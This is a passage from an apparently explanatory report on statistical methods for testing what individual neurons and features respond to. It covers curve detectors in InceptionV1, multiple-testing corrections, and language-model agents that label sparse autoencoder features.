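The control row has a mean of 0, but the individual control edits still change the neuron's activation. Ignoring the signs, they change it by 0.2 on average, about a fifth as much as changing the number does. Six edits also can't show that the true mean is 0. A standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from about −0.27 to 0.27, so the control edits could have a systematic effect about a quarter as large as the effect of number. The data support calling the neuron more sensitive to number than to these edits, but not insensitive to them.

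### Paired and unpaired scores

All these scores use the difference within each pair, which removes whatever the two sentences share. That makes the effect easier to detect but can also make the neuron look more informative than it is. Suppose the neuron's activations for the six singular sentences were 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Adding the differences from the table gives 1.2, 1.9, 3.1, 4.3, 4.8 and 6.0 for the plural sentences. The activation rises in every pair, yet an activation near 3 could easily come from either group.

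*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* scores this kind of overlap with *Cliff's delta*, which compares every plural sentence with every singular one, matched or not. It is the share of comparisons in which the plural sentence has the higher activation minus the share in which it has the lower one. It's 1 if every plural activation is above every singular one, −1 if every one is below, and around 0 if neither group tends to be higher. In the invented example, the plural activation is higher in 24 of the 36 comparisons and lower in 12, so Cliff's delta is only 0.33.

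Parker and Newsome recommend a closely related measure for nerve cells, the area under the ROC curve. To draw this curve, the experimenter counts how often each of two stimuli produces a response above a threshold, and repeats this for every possible threshold. The area is 0.5 when the two sets of responses are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It equals the chance that a random response from one set is higher than a random response from the other, counting ties as half. For the invented neuron it is 24/36, or 0.67. Neither measure assumes that the activations follow a bell curve, which is useful because ReLU neurons often output exactly 0.

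The paired score shows that making the subject plural raises this neuron's activation. The unpaired score shows how well anyone could tell singular from plural using the activation for one sentence, without comparing it to the activation for the other. A later layer can't make that comparison either, though it can combine this neuron's activation with those of other neurons that carry information about the background.

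### A score that resamples one input at a time

Hand-written pairs work when the experimenter already has a property in mind. When the input is a list of measurements, a program can make the changes automatically. Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, did this for a network that sorts simulated particle collisions. The network had to separate collisions that produced "stops", hypothetical partners of the top quark, from a background of mostly ordinary top quarks. Its input for each collision was 19 numbers, such as the momenta and angles of the particles.

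They scored how much a neuron depends on input number i with the *activation difference*:

AD_i(z) = (1/σ_z) · Σ_x p(x) · Σ_v p(v | other inputs) · |z(x) − z(x with x_i = v)|

From right to left, the parts of the formula are:

- **|z(x) − z(x with x_i = v)|** is the change in the neuron's activation z when the value v replaces input i and all the other inputs stay the same. The vertical bars drop the sign, so rises and falls can't cancel.
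- **Σ_v p(v | other inputs)** averages this change over replacement values, weighting each by how likely it is given the rest of the collision.
- **Σ_x p(x)** averages the result over collisions in the data, which provides the varied backgrounds.
- **1/σ_z** divides by the standard deviation of the neuron's activation over the dataset, so that a neuron with a large range doesn't get a high score just for that reason.

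A score of 0.5 therefore means that replacing the input typically changes the activation by half of its normal spread. Because the score uses absolute values, a neuron that reacts at all will score above 0, so the score for one input is most informative when compared with the scores for the others. Roxlo and Reece used the score to rank the inputs to each neuron and never compared scores between neurons.

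The second average is the weak point. Working out how likely each value is given all the other inputs is difficult, so they approximated it by drawing the replacement from the whole dataset, as if the inputs were independent. But some of the inputs are related. The missing momentum, for example, is defined as minus the sum of the momenta of all the visible particles, so replacing it alone can create a combination that real collisions rarely or never produce. Similarly, changing "key" to "keys" without changing the verb gives "The keys opens the door".

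The exact formula and the approximation can give different scores in the small network. Suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal in the data, so that the only inputs are 00 and 11, each half of the time. The neuron h2 is then 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With the exact formula, x1 can only be replaced by the value it already has, so the activation difference is 0. With the approximation, half of the replacements of x1 in 11 produce 01, which lowers h2 by 1, while no replacement in 00 changes h2. The average change is 0.25, and dividing it by the standard deviation gives a score of 0.5.

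Each answer has some merit. The exact formula gives 0 because x1 never varies on its own in the data. The approximation correctly shows that the neuron reacts to x1, but it uses an input that the network never receives in practice. Anyone who uses the score on correlated inputs should check that some of the altered examples make sense.

### Testing thousands of neurons at once

A *p-value* is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers often call a result significant when p is below 0.05. By that standard, a test of 10,000 neurons that have nothing to do with number will produce about 500 false hits. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) studies a language model with 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), where the same threshold would give about 23,000 false hits at each token position.

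*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a famous case of this problem. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. The 2025 paper reproduces the effect with BERT, an older language model, using randomly set weights. The researchers tested whether activations in each layer were related to the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews. Several combinations of activations came out as significant, even though the model had never learned anything.

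The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 neurons, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false hit below 5%, but it can miss many real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni's correction. It controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of hits that are false. As *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains, the researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that is no larger than k × 0.05 / m. That result and all those before it count as hits. With five tests, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.018, 0.029, 0.041 and 0.30, the first three are hits. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would give four hits, and Bonferroni's correction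 would give one.

That paper notes that the procedure assumes the tests are independent. Tests on different neurons often aren't independent when they use the same sentences. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows for dependence, but its thresholds are about ten times smaller for 10,000 neurons.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* instead controls the false discovery rate with *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the features that have the same correlations with one another but no connection of their own to the property under test. A feature counts as a discovery only if its association with the property is stronger than its copy's by a large enough margin. According to the paper, researchers can then report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". But the guarantee covers only the average over many repetitions of the experiment, so a particular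 list of 129 could contain more than 13 false discoveries, and the method doesn't identify which ones they are.

These corrections don't help if the difference is real but unrelated to what the network learned. "Key" and "keys" enter a network as different lists of numbers, so even in an untrained network many neurons will have different activations for the two words. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights. Comparing the trained network with 20 random ones is enough to reach p = 1/21, just below 0.05. If a matched-pair experiment finds equally large effects in the random networks, its result reflects the difference between the words rather than what the network learned.

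### Testing against a minimum effect

With enough sentences, even a negligible difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose a neuron's activation is higher for plural subjects by an average of 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.01 across sentence pairs. This difference isn't significant with 100 pairs, but with 1,000 pairs p is about 0.002, although the neuron hasn't changed. So the result of testing whether the difference is exactly zero depends mostly on how many sentences the experimenter used.

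A better test is whether the difference exceeds a margin chosen in advance. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, uses this test on networks with seven or eight internal neurons, suppressing some neurons and measuring the change in a target neuron. The margin is a fraction of the target neuron's standard deviation, with a minimum for neurons that barely vary. With 512 inputs, every margin from 0.001 to 0.2 standard deviations produced the same groups of linked neurons within each of the eight cases, which had between 6 and 16 groups each. A margin of zero produced between 28 and 90 groups, and in two cases the number was still growing as Bleher added inputs.

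The extra links arise partly because Bleher used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ignores changes of exactly zero when the margin is zero. A neuron that did not change on most inputs could therefore pass because of the few on which it did. With a positive margin, each zero counts as evidence against an effect.

Suppose the experimenter had set the margin at 0.5 for the invented neuron. All six differences are larger than that. If the typical difference were 0.5, each difference would have an even chance of being larger, so the chance that all six were larger would be 1 in 64, or p ≈ 0.016. That is enough for one neuron chosen beforehand. But it isn't enough for a search through 10,000 neurons with Bonferroni's correction, and six pairs can't give a smaller p-value. Bleher gives the minimum number of pairs as log₂(m/α), where m is the number of tests and α is the threshold before correction.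 At a threshold of 0.05, 10,000 neurons require 18 pairs and 458,752 neurons require 24.

These minimums are enough only if every pair differs in the predicted direction. In Bleher's networks, finding any link took at least 13 inputs, but the results stabilized only at 128.

A minimum-effect test can also miss a real but narrow effect. Bleher calculates that if a neuron changes a lot on some inputs and not at all on the rest, the test detects the effect only when the first group makes up more than about 29% of the inputs. The Pythia feature for human plurals could fail the test if only a quarter of the test nouns referred to people, however many sentences the experimenter added. Scoring the human and non-human nouns separately would reveal the effect.

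## Curve detectors in an image network

Clocks appear in many of the photographs that most strongly activate neuron 379 in layer 3b of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. A clock has a round rim, so the neuron might respond to clocks or to curves. Nick Cammarata and coauthors raised this problem in 2020, in a study of ten neurons in that layer that they thought detected curves. Gorton wrote in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) that the curve detectors are probably the best-understood neurons in InceptionV1.

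### Evidence from photographs

The neuron, labeled 3b:379, has an activation above zero in only about 11% of cases, and the weighted sum that goes into its ReLU averages about −200. High activations are far rarer than low ones, so the photographs with the highest activations are a small and unusual sample. Clocks could be common in that sample simply because they have such clean arcs.

To get a fairer sample, the researchers divided the range of activations into bands of 100 units and drew the same number of images at random from each band. Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. His four groups were curves at roughly the neuron's preferred angle, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred angle.

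The groups separated well. The strongest activations came from clear curves at the preferred angle. Weakly positive ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly rotated. Sums near zero came mostly from straight lines, along with some curves about 45 degrees off. Curves rotated further than that gave the most negative sums. We couldn't have seen this from the activation alone, because ReLU turns every negative sum into 0.

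But strong activations are very rare. After the researchers adjusted for how common each activation level is, most of the images Cammarata had labelled as curves activated the neuron barely or not at all. They attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and to the scarcity of clear curves in photographs.

They also questioned whether counting images was the right measure, since a barely active neuron adds little to the next layer's sums. They instead multiplied each activation by its probability to get its contribution to the neuron's expected (average) activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 in 10% of cases and 600 in 0.2%. The weak activations are fifty times as common, but they add 1 to the average while the strong ones add 1.2. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379.

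The other 45% could come from labelling errors, from noisy images that happen to activate the neuron, or from something else that the neuron responds to. The researchers investigated using *attribution*, which traces an activation back to its causes. Before ReLU, a neuron's value is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, so multiplying each incoming activation by its weight gives that input's exact contribution. To visualize these contributions, they generated an image that strongly activated the same combination of neurons in the previous layer. These visualizations showed faint curves in many of the images that Cammarata had labelled as having none.

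This evidence is weaker than it looks because the pictures show what the contributing neurons respond to most strongly, which isn't necessarily what was in the photograph. If a curve-preferring neuron in the previous layer responded to a patch of fur, the picture could still show a curve. Cammarata also had trouble judging faint curves because looking at hundreds in a row had given him afterimages.

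### Drawn curves and angles

Photographs aren't labelled with the angle and radius of each curve, and two photographs usually differ in many other ways. Researchers who study the eye face the same problem. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) explains that with simple stimuli that have one or two adjustable properties, a researcher can plot a tuning curve directly. Working out the relevant property from complex images is harder, because the researcher needs a model that can predict the responses and must then analyse that model.

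Cammarata and his coauthors used both kinds of stimulus. They first rotated photographs that activated one of the ten neurons and recorded the activations of all ten. Each neuron's activation followed a rough bell curve around its preferred angle, and as one neuron switched off, another switched on. This is hard to explain if 3b:379 detects clocks, since a rotated clock is still a clock.

The researchers then drew curves, varying orientation and curvature separately. Some of these plain drawings raised the neuron's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the photographs. The activations on photographs have a long tail, so this is less extraordinary than it would be on a bell curve, but it clearly shows that the neuron can activate strongly without a clock in the image. The drawings that activated the neuron most had about the same orientation and curvature as images made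 by *feature visualization*, a technique in which a program adjusts pixels to maximize the neuron's activation.

The neuron responded to a wider range of orientations when arcs were tightly curved than when they were nearly straight. This is because a tight arc turns through many directions along its length, so some part of it is likely to match the preferred curve even after a rotation. A full circle contains curves of every orientation, while a straight line contains none. Orientation and curvature therefore interact, and a single measure of orientation tuning would not show how the tuning varies with curvature.

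The researchers changed colour and fill as controls. The neuron still responded to curves, which fits what they had seen in photographs with different lighting, colours and textures.

The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that the neuron responds to any shape whose lines point in the right directions. This was plausible because straight edges at certain orientations partly activate it. They drew angles, each made of two straight lines meeting at a corner, and varied their orientation and how wide they opened. The neuron responded when either arm of the angle lined up with part of its preferred curve, so the activations formed two bands, one for each arm. It responded most strongly where the bands met, at the angle that most resembled the curve.

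In another series, the researchers gradually rounded off the corner until the angle became an arc. The highest activation rose at every step. If only the directions of the two arms mattered, we wouldn't expect rounding the corner to increase the activation. The results support the view that the detectors respond more strongly to curves than to angles, though not exclusively to curves.

Some barely visible changes in the orientation or curvature of the drawings moved the activation by several standard deviations. The researchers call the neurons fragile, and found the same problem as early as the second layer of the network. An experimenter who compared only two drawings might happen to pick a pair on either side of one of these jumps and conclude that the neuron is extremely sensitive to orientation. Testing many nearby angles and radii shows which changes are part of the broad bell-shaped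 response and which are local jumps.

### Why small differences show up best on the slope

Even with a perfectly smooth tuning curve, the result of a comparison depends on where the two stimuli fall. Take a bell curve with a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 20 degrees:

f(θ) = exp(−θ² / (2 × 20²))

Here θ is the distance from the preferred angle. Moving from 0° to 5° lowers the response by 0.03, from 1.00 to 0.97. Moving from 20° to 25° lowers it by 0.15, from 0.61 to 0.46, which is almost five times as much. The curve is flat at the peak and steepest at 20°, one standard deviation from the peak.

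When responses are noisy, the size of a difference has to be measured relative to their spread, as in d′. The table assumes the noise is the same at every angle.

| Angles compared | Difference in response | d′ with noise of 0.1 | d′ with noise of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 5° | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 20° and 25° | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 0° and 90° | 1.00 | 10 | 2 |
| 20° and 110° | 0.61 | 6.1 | 1.2 |

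For two angles 5 degrees apart, the slope is better at either noise level. For angles 90 degrees apart, the peak is better, because one of the two responses is close to zero. Butts and Goldman found the same pattern in their model neuron. It best distinguished stimuli 6 degrees apart on the steep part of its curve, however much noise they added, and stimuli 180 degrees apart when one of them was near the peak.

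The noise level matters when any angle could appear, because the neuron's response then has to distinguish similar angles as well as very different ones. Raising the noise from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the d′ between 20° and 25° to 0.3, but the d′ between 0° and 90° is still 2. This is why the best-encoded stimulus in Butts and Goldman's model moved from the slope of the tuning curve to its peak as they added noise.

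*Fisher information* is a common measure of how well a neuron distinguishes neighbouring stimuli. For Gaussian noise with constant standard deviation σ, it equals f′(θ)²/σ², where f′(θ) is the slope of the tuning curve at stimulus θ. It is zero at the peak of the curve, and *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task* uses it to explain why a neuron distinguishes stimuli best on the flanks when noise is low.

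A curve neuron in InceptionV1 has no random noise, but differences in radius or background between photographs can hide the effect of a 5-degree rotation near the peak, much as noise would. Someone could also wrongly conclude that the neuron's output doesn't depend on orientation by testing two angles so far from the peak that ReLU outputs 0 for both.

A neuron's activation changes little near its peak, but its neighbours' activations can change more. Suppose ten neurons with the bell curve above have preferred angles 36 degrees apart. When a curve turns 5 degrees away from the first neuron's preferred angle, that neuron's activation falls by only 0.03, while the activation of the neighbour on that side rises from 0.20 to 0.30. The neighbour's activation also shows the direction of the turn, which the first neuron's can't because it is the same at 5° and −5°.

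### How well the four claims hold up

Cammarata and his coauthors made four claims about the curve detectors: *causality*, *generality*, *purity* and *family*. The evidence for them is not equally strong.

They used "causality" to mean that curves themselves activate the neurons, rather than something that tends to appear with curves. The drawings are good evidence for this because they contain little besides curves. Feature visualization also supports it, because it kept producing curves even when the researchers optimized the images to differ from one another.

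In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues worked out from InceptionV1's weights how its curve neurons detect curves, then built a small network by hand on the same principles. Its artificial curve neurons responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's did, across a range of radii and orientations. These experiments explain what causes the neurons to activate, but not how much the network's final answer depends on that activation.

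A small doubt remains about whether curve neurons respond only to the curve itself. Their feature visualizations also contain short lines perpendicular to the curve, which the researchers call "combing". The researchers suggest that real curves often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel or the markings on a clock, but they also give other explanations and don't favour any of them. Comparing a neuron's activation on the same arc drawn with and without these lines would show how much they add.

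Generality means that the neurons respond to many kinds of curve. The tests with different radii, colours and fills support this within the range the researchers drew. The sudden jumps limit the claim, because a neuron that tolerates a large change in colour may still react sharply to a tiny change in shape.

The evidence for purity, the claim that the neurons have no meaningful second function, is weaker. Curves and imperfect curves made up only 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379, the only neuron for which the researchers manually labelled images. A strong second function is unlikely, because they deliberately sampled many images with high activations and most of those showed curves. But a weak response to something unrelated would be much easier to miss among the many low activations.

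Layer 3b also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles. Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to split one of them, 3b:359, mainly into three features. Two of these each responded to a single curve, and the third responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This fits the idea that the neuron combines two separate properties, but it is only one example in what Gorton calls a very early report.

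The last claim, family, is that the neurons together cover every orientation. The ten neurons don't quite do this, because their tuning curves leave two large gaps and some smaller ones. The 2020 study partly explained these gaps by pointing to the double-curve neurons. Gorton repeated the drawn-curve experiment on sparse autoencoder features. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps.

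However, the number of curve features may depend more on the autoencoder than on the network. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle, which has no natural divisions. Autoencoders with more features available divided the circle into smaller pieces, and the training error kept falling until there were dozens of features.

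In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, argue that the same thing happened with curves in InceptionV1. In their view, the neurons and the autoencoder features are both slices of one continuous *manifold*, a set of layer states that changes smoothly as the curve turns. Their method looks for small groups of directions, called blocks, instead of single directions. One block stayed active when they showed the network drawn curves at every angle.

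The block's contribution to the layer state, m(θ), returns to its starting point after a full turn, so Fel and colleagues could write it as a sum of waves:

m(θ) = Σ_ω [a_ω cos(ωθ) + b_ω sin(ωθ)]

Here a_ω and b_ω are fixed lists of numbers, and ω is the number of times the wave repeats in a full turn. The waves with ω equal to 1, 2 and 3 accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The wave with ω = 2 is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some curve neurons respond similarly to both.

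A weighted sum of a few such waves can produce a neuron with a single preferred angle. For example, cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ is 3 at 0°, falls to 0 at 45° and stays below 0.06 at angles farther from 0°. Applying ReLU leaves a single bump and a small ripple. Shifting θ moves the bump to another angle, so the same three waves can produce a family of curve neurons.

Fel and colleagues chose a method suited to finding manifolds, and they acknowledge that enough waves can describe any pattern. They therefore compared their result with a random baseline and found it was far from random. If they are right, the 2020 tuning curves are still accurate measurements, but the layer contains one property, orientation, instead of ten separate curve properties, and each neuron measures orientation over a different range.

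*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors outside InceptionV1, in a vision transformer. This newer kind of image network divides a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The researchers repeated the drawn-curve test on sparse autoencoder features in the second layer. Each curve feature responded to a particular angle, and together the features covered the full range.

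### Drawn shapes in other networks

Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, applied the approach to several families of vision transformers, using striped patterns called gratings. They tested all 720 combinations of 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four stripe positions. For each unit, they combined the responses to the four positions and chose the stripe width at which the unit was most selective for orientation.

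Choosing the best of five stripe widths makes selectivity look stronger than it is. Mohan and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the orientation labels many times and again choosing the best of the five widths after each shuffle. They counted a unit as selective if fewer than 5% of the shuffles scored at least as high as the real data. In most models, orientation influenced the layer state most strongly in the early or middle layers. How a model was trained mattered more than its size. The selective units typically fell to half their peak response 15 to 40 degrees from the preferred angle. The bell curve above is within this range, falling to half its peak at about 24 degrees.

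The share of selective units needs careful interpretation because about 5% of units would pass by chance. The score also subtracts each unit's lowest response and ignores the size of what remains, so a unit whose activation varies smoothly between 10.00 and 10.01 would score the same as one that varies between 0 and 1, even though orientation hardly changes the first unit's activation.

Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, started with drawings and checked photographs afterwards, the reverse of the order in the curve-detector study. The drawings were 362 simple closed shapes that neuroscientists had used to study V4, an area in the middle of the monkey visual system. Many V4 neurons respond to a certain curvature at a certain place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. Pospisil and colleagues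 looked for the same kind of preference in 22,096 units of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

They modelled each unit's response as one bell curve for curvature multiplied by another for position around the outline, and measured the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. The best V4 neuron reached 0.80, and the AlexNet unit that most resembled V4 neurons overall reached 0.77. In an untrained copy of AlexNet, only about 14% of units scored above 0.5, and none came close to the best trained units. Shuffling each unit's responses among the shapes brought 99% of the correlations below 0.07, so the model wasn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary responses.

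A good fit at one position wasn't enough to show what a unit represented. One unit in AlexNet's second layer seemed to respond most to points at the upper left. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87% of the maximum, but the pattern of its responses to different shapes had almost completely changed. Another unit in the same layer responded as strongly to lines and textures in photographs, such as those of a bedspread, as to the outlines of objects. Units in the middle layers responded to actual outlines more often, and one responded to the lower edges of dogs' paws.

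Photographs were especially important for testing the deepest layers. Pospisil and colleagues took the ten units in each layer that most resembled V4 neurons and compared their highest activation on 50,000 photographs with their highest on the drawn shapes. The peak for photographs was about twice as high in the second to fourth layers, and more than eight times as high in the last. One last-layer unit was the network's output for "red wolf". It responded systematically to drawn shapes with points like ears, but testing it only with those shapes would have revealed just a small part of what activates it.

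## Matched prompts in language models, and agents that write them

An experimenter can rotate a curve one degree at a time and plot a neuron's responses as a tuning curve, but there is no word halfway between "dog" and "dogs". Experiments with text therefore usually compare two matched groups of prompts, one with the property and one without it.

Some properties, such as being written in Portuguese, belong to a whole passage. A feature has a separate activation on each token, so the experimenter also needs a rule for combining them into a single number. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the rule determines which of two sentences scores higher. One feature responds weakly to Portuguese. In an English sentence that lists the words "Lisboa, fado, obrigado, pastel", its activation reached 5.56 on one token and stayed at 0 on the rest. In a Portuguese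 sentence, it was active on three tokens but never rose above 2.96. The English sentence scores higher if the rule is to take the highest activation, but the Portuguese sentence scores higher, by 2.60 to 1.85, if the rule is to average the three highest.

Matched prompts also help with a weakness in the standard way of labeling features, which is to show a language model the texts that activate a feature most and ask what they have in common. This takes little work, but it has the same problem as the clocks in the curve-detector study. Suppose the strongest texts are all French complaints about broken printers. "French", "complaints" and "printers" are equally good labels, and more texts of the same kind won't help to choose between them, but a French recipe and an English complaint about a printer would.

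### Agents that run the experiments

Writing such prompts for thousands of features takes a lot of work, so researchers have started to give the task to *agents*, language models that can run tools and choose their next step from the results. Tamar Rott Shaham and coauthors introduced the forerunner, MAIA, in 2024 to study neurons in image networks. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA that can retrieve the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones and measure the neuron's activation on the results. The agent must label the neuron after 25 rounds.

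An agent can make a matched pair by editing an image. If a neuron is active for a photo of a dog on a lawn, the agent can ask for the same lawn without the dog. But *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) argues that MAIA and similar methods concentrate on examples with high activations. A neuron may have no well-defined function, and an agent that looks only at the images that activate it most could still assign it one.

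### How InterpAgent tests a label

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, apply the idea to text. Their system, InterpAgent, has one part that searches for features and another that explains them. They tested it mainly on sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2, a family of Google language models.

The explaining part starts with one or more candidate labels. For each label, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. It runs them through the model, records the feature's activations and gives the label seven scores:

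| Score | How it works |
|---|---|
| Detection | A language model reads the label and ten texts, and says which texts should activate the feature |
| Fuzzing | A language model says whether, going by the label, one or two randomly highlighted tokens caused the activation |
| Surprisal | A language model rates how well each text fits the label, and the score compares activating texts with the others |
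| Embedding similarity | A smaller model measures how close the label is in meaning to each group of texts |
| p-value | A t-test compares the activations of the two groups |
| Cohen's d | Essentially d′, calculated from the activations of the two groups |
| Judge | A language model rates how well the label describes up to ten activating texts |

InterpAgent ranks the labels on each score and averages the seven ranks. It then proposes revisions to a label based on the scores where it did worst. A poor detection score, for example, suggests that the label is too broad. InterpAgent stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the same label stays on top and new controls reveal no mistakes. If two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic.

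Only the p-value and Cohen's d use the size of the activations, and they overlap heavily because, when each group contains n prompts, the t statistic behind the p-value is d × √(n/2). The other five scores depend on how a language model, or the smaller embedding model, processes the label. Fuzzing highlights random tokens, so the correct answer will often be that they didn't cause the activation, but the score rises only when the language model answers that they did.

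The whole process took 13 calls to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and cost about 0.6 cents per feature, compared with one call and 0.02 cents for a label based only on the strongest examples.

### A French feature and an unsettled one

The initial label for feature 9004 in Gemma's first layer described expressions of "knowledge and understanding", particularly about technology and troubleshooting. It scored fairly well on detection, at 0.89, which with five texts of each kind corresponds to one missed activating text and nine correct classifications. It also had the best surprisal score of the five labels that InterpAgent compared. But the prompts written to fit the label activated the feature no more than their controls did (Cohen's d of 0).

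All four revised labels mentioned that the activating texts were in informal French, which the original label did not. The winning label described informal French syntax and phrases, particularly in discussions of technology, troubleshooting and online communication, and had a Cohen's d of 2.53.

The scores showing this improvement are less reliable than they seem. The four revised labels are nearly identical in meaning, yet their values of Cohen's d are 2.53, 2.24, 1.39 and −0.72. The negative value means that prompts meant to activate the feature activated it less than the controls did. Labels this similar should lead to nearly the same predictions, so most of the variation probably comes from which prompts the agent happened to write.

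The revised labels also all kept the reference to technology. A factorial design would test whether that reference belongs, by pairing both French and English with technology and with another topic, such as cooking. Adding formality as a third property, either formal or informal, would double the combinations to eight. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the feature responds to French in general, or to a few common French words.

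The other case is feature 12773 in layer 4. One starting label was "Coding snippets and equations", and another described terms from medical research. InterpAgent proposed revised labels about pharmacology and geometry, compound words, hyphens, and Spanish word forms, but none ranked above either starting label. Cohen's d was 13.07 for code and equations and 8.54 for one of the labels about pharmacology and geometry, so quite different prompts activated the feature strongly. InterpAgent marked the feature as polysemantic.

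That may be right, but the tie only shows that no proposed label clearly beat the others. Code, equations and hyphenated drug names might share some property that the agent never proposed, such as unusual sequences of tokens, in which case the feature would have a single meaning.

### Why the win rates are weak evidence

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured how often a revised label ranked above the original one-shot label, with three different language models running the agent:

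| Model running the agent | Original label won | A revised label won | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.6% | 63.5% | 1,600 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.8% | 79.2% | 300 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.7% | 83.3% | 60 |

They conclude that revision consistently improves on one-shot labels. But up to four revised labels competed with a single original. If all five were equally good, a revised label would win 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that. With Claude, the original won on 16.7% of the features, and the labels from the four rounds of revision won on 16.7%, 21.7%, 21.7% and 23.3%.

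GPT-4o mini did worse than this benchmark. Its original label won more often than the label from any single round of revision. So the win rates don't show that a revised label is usually better than the original. A fairer test would compare only the final label with the original on new prompts.

A different experiment gives better evidence that the search part of InterpAgent works. Leo Gao and coauthors had trained a small language model on Python code so that most of its weights were zero, which makes its neurons easier to interpret. They had found, by hand, four neurons involved in closing strings of text with the right kind of quotation mark. InterpAgent searched the same layer for neurons that distinguished 16 kinds of Python code, using 100 prompts of each kind, and found two of the four.

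The other two show that a search's results depend on its groups of prompts and on where the measurements are taken. The first responds to both single and double quotation marks, so it didn't distinguish the two groups. The second appears in a different set of numbers from the one InterpAgent measured.

InterpAgent labelled 14 of the neurons it had found and wrote new prompts to test the labels. Its predictions were right 75% of the time on average. The neuron for class definitions had a Cohen's d of 60.6 in the search but only 69% accuracy on the new prompts. A very large difference between two prepared groups of prompts therefore does not guarantee that a label will be accurate on new ones.

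### Texts just outside the label

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, describe another agent, DAFI, which tests labels in a simpler way. A language model writes positive prompts, which should activate the feature, and *boundary prompts*, which are close in meaning but fall just outside the label. If A is the share of positive prompts that activate the feature and B is the share of boundary prompts that don't, the label's input score is

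S = 2AB / (A + B)

The score is the harmonic mean of A and B, which is low if either part is low. A label so broad that A is 1 and B is 0.2 scores 0.33, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.6. A label needs at least 0.8 on both parts to pass. DAFI revises labels that fail, for up to ten rounds.

On 100 features, DAFI's mean input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent called SAGE. The gap was largest for boundary prompts, which left the feature inactive 91.2% of the time for DAFI's labels and 72.8% for SAGE's. For positive prompts, the results were 91.6% and 84.6%. DAFI's advantage was therefore mainly in marking where a feature stops responding, which is hard to learn from strong examples alone.

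Liu and colleagues also report that revision raised the share of 250 features passing every test from 8% to 80%, a much larger improvement. The tests cover DAFI's descriptions of a feature's input, its effect on the model's output, and how the two relate. The input score rose only from 83.3% to 93.3%, so most of the improvement came from the other two descriptions.

The tests also depend on the label, so a label that is too narrow can get a perfect score. One feature in layer 18 responded to Italian words that combine "in" with "the", such as "nel" and "nella". A label describing only these words scored 1.0 on both parts. Yet the feature's activation was 40.25 for the English string "InThe" and only 17.75 for "Nella". The boundary prompts evidently didn't include anything like "InThe", and the positive prompts couldn't, because the label was about Italian.

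One of DAFI's tools found "InThe" without a hypothesis about it. The tool places nearly every token in the model's vocabulary, about 256,000, in a short fixed context and measures the feature's activation. It found 22 tokens that activated the feature, none of which appeared in the 45 stored examples from ordinary text. The scan is a useful check because the agent doesn't choose which tokens to include.

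The agent still has to choose the context for each token. For another feature in the same layer, each token in the first scan came at the start of a text, and the activation was zero every time. When the agent put "Despite" before each token, 39 tokens activated the feature, including "soundness" and "flawless".

### Finding the right feature for a concept

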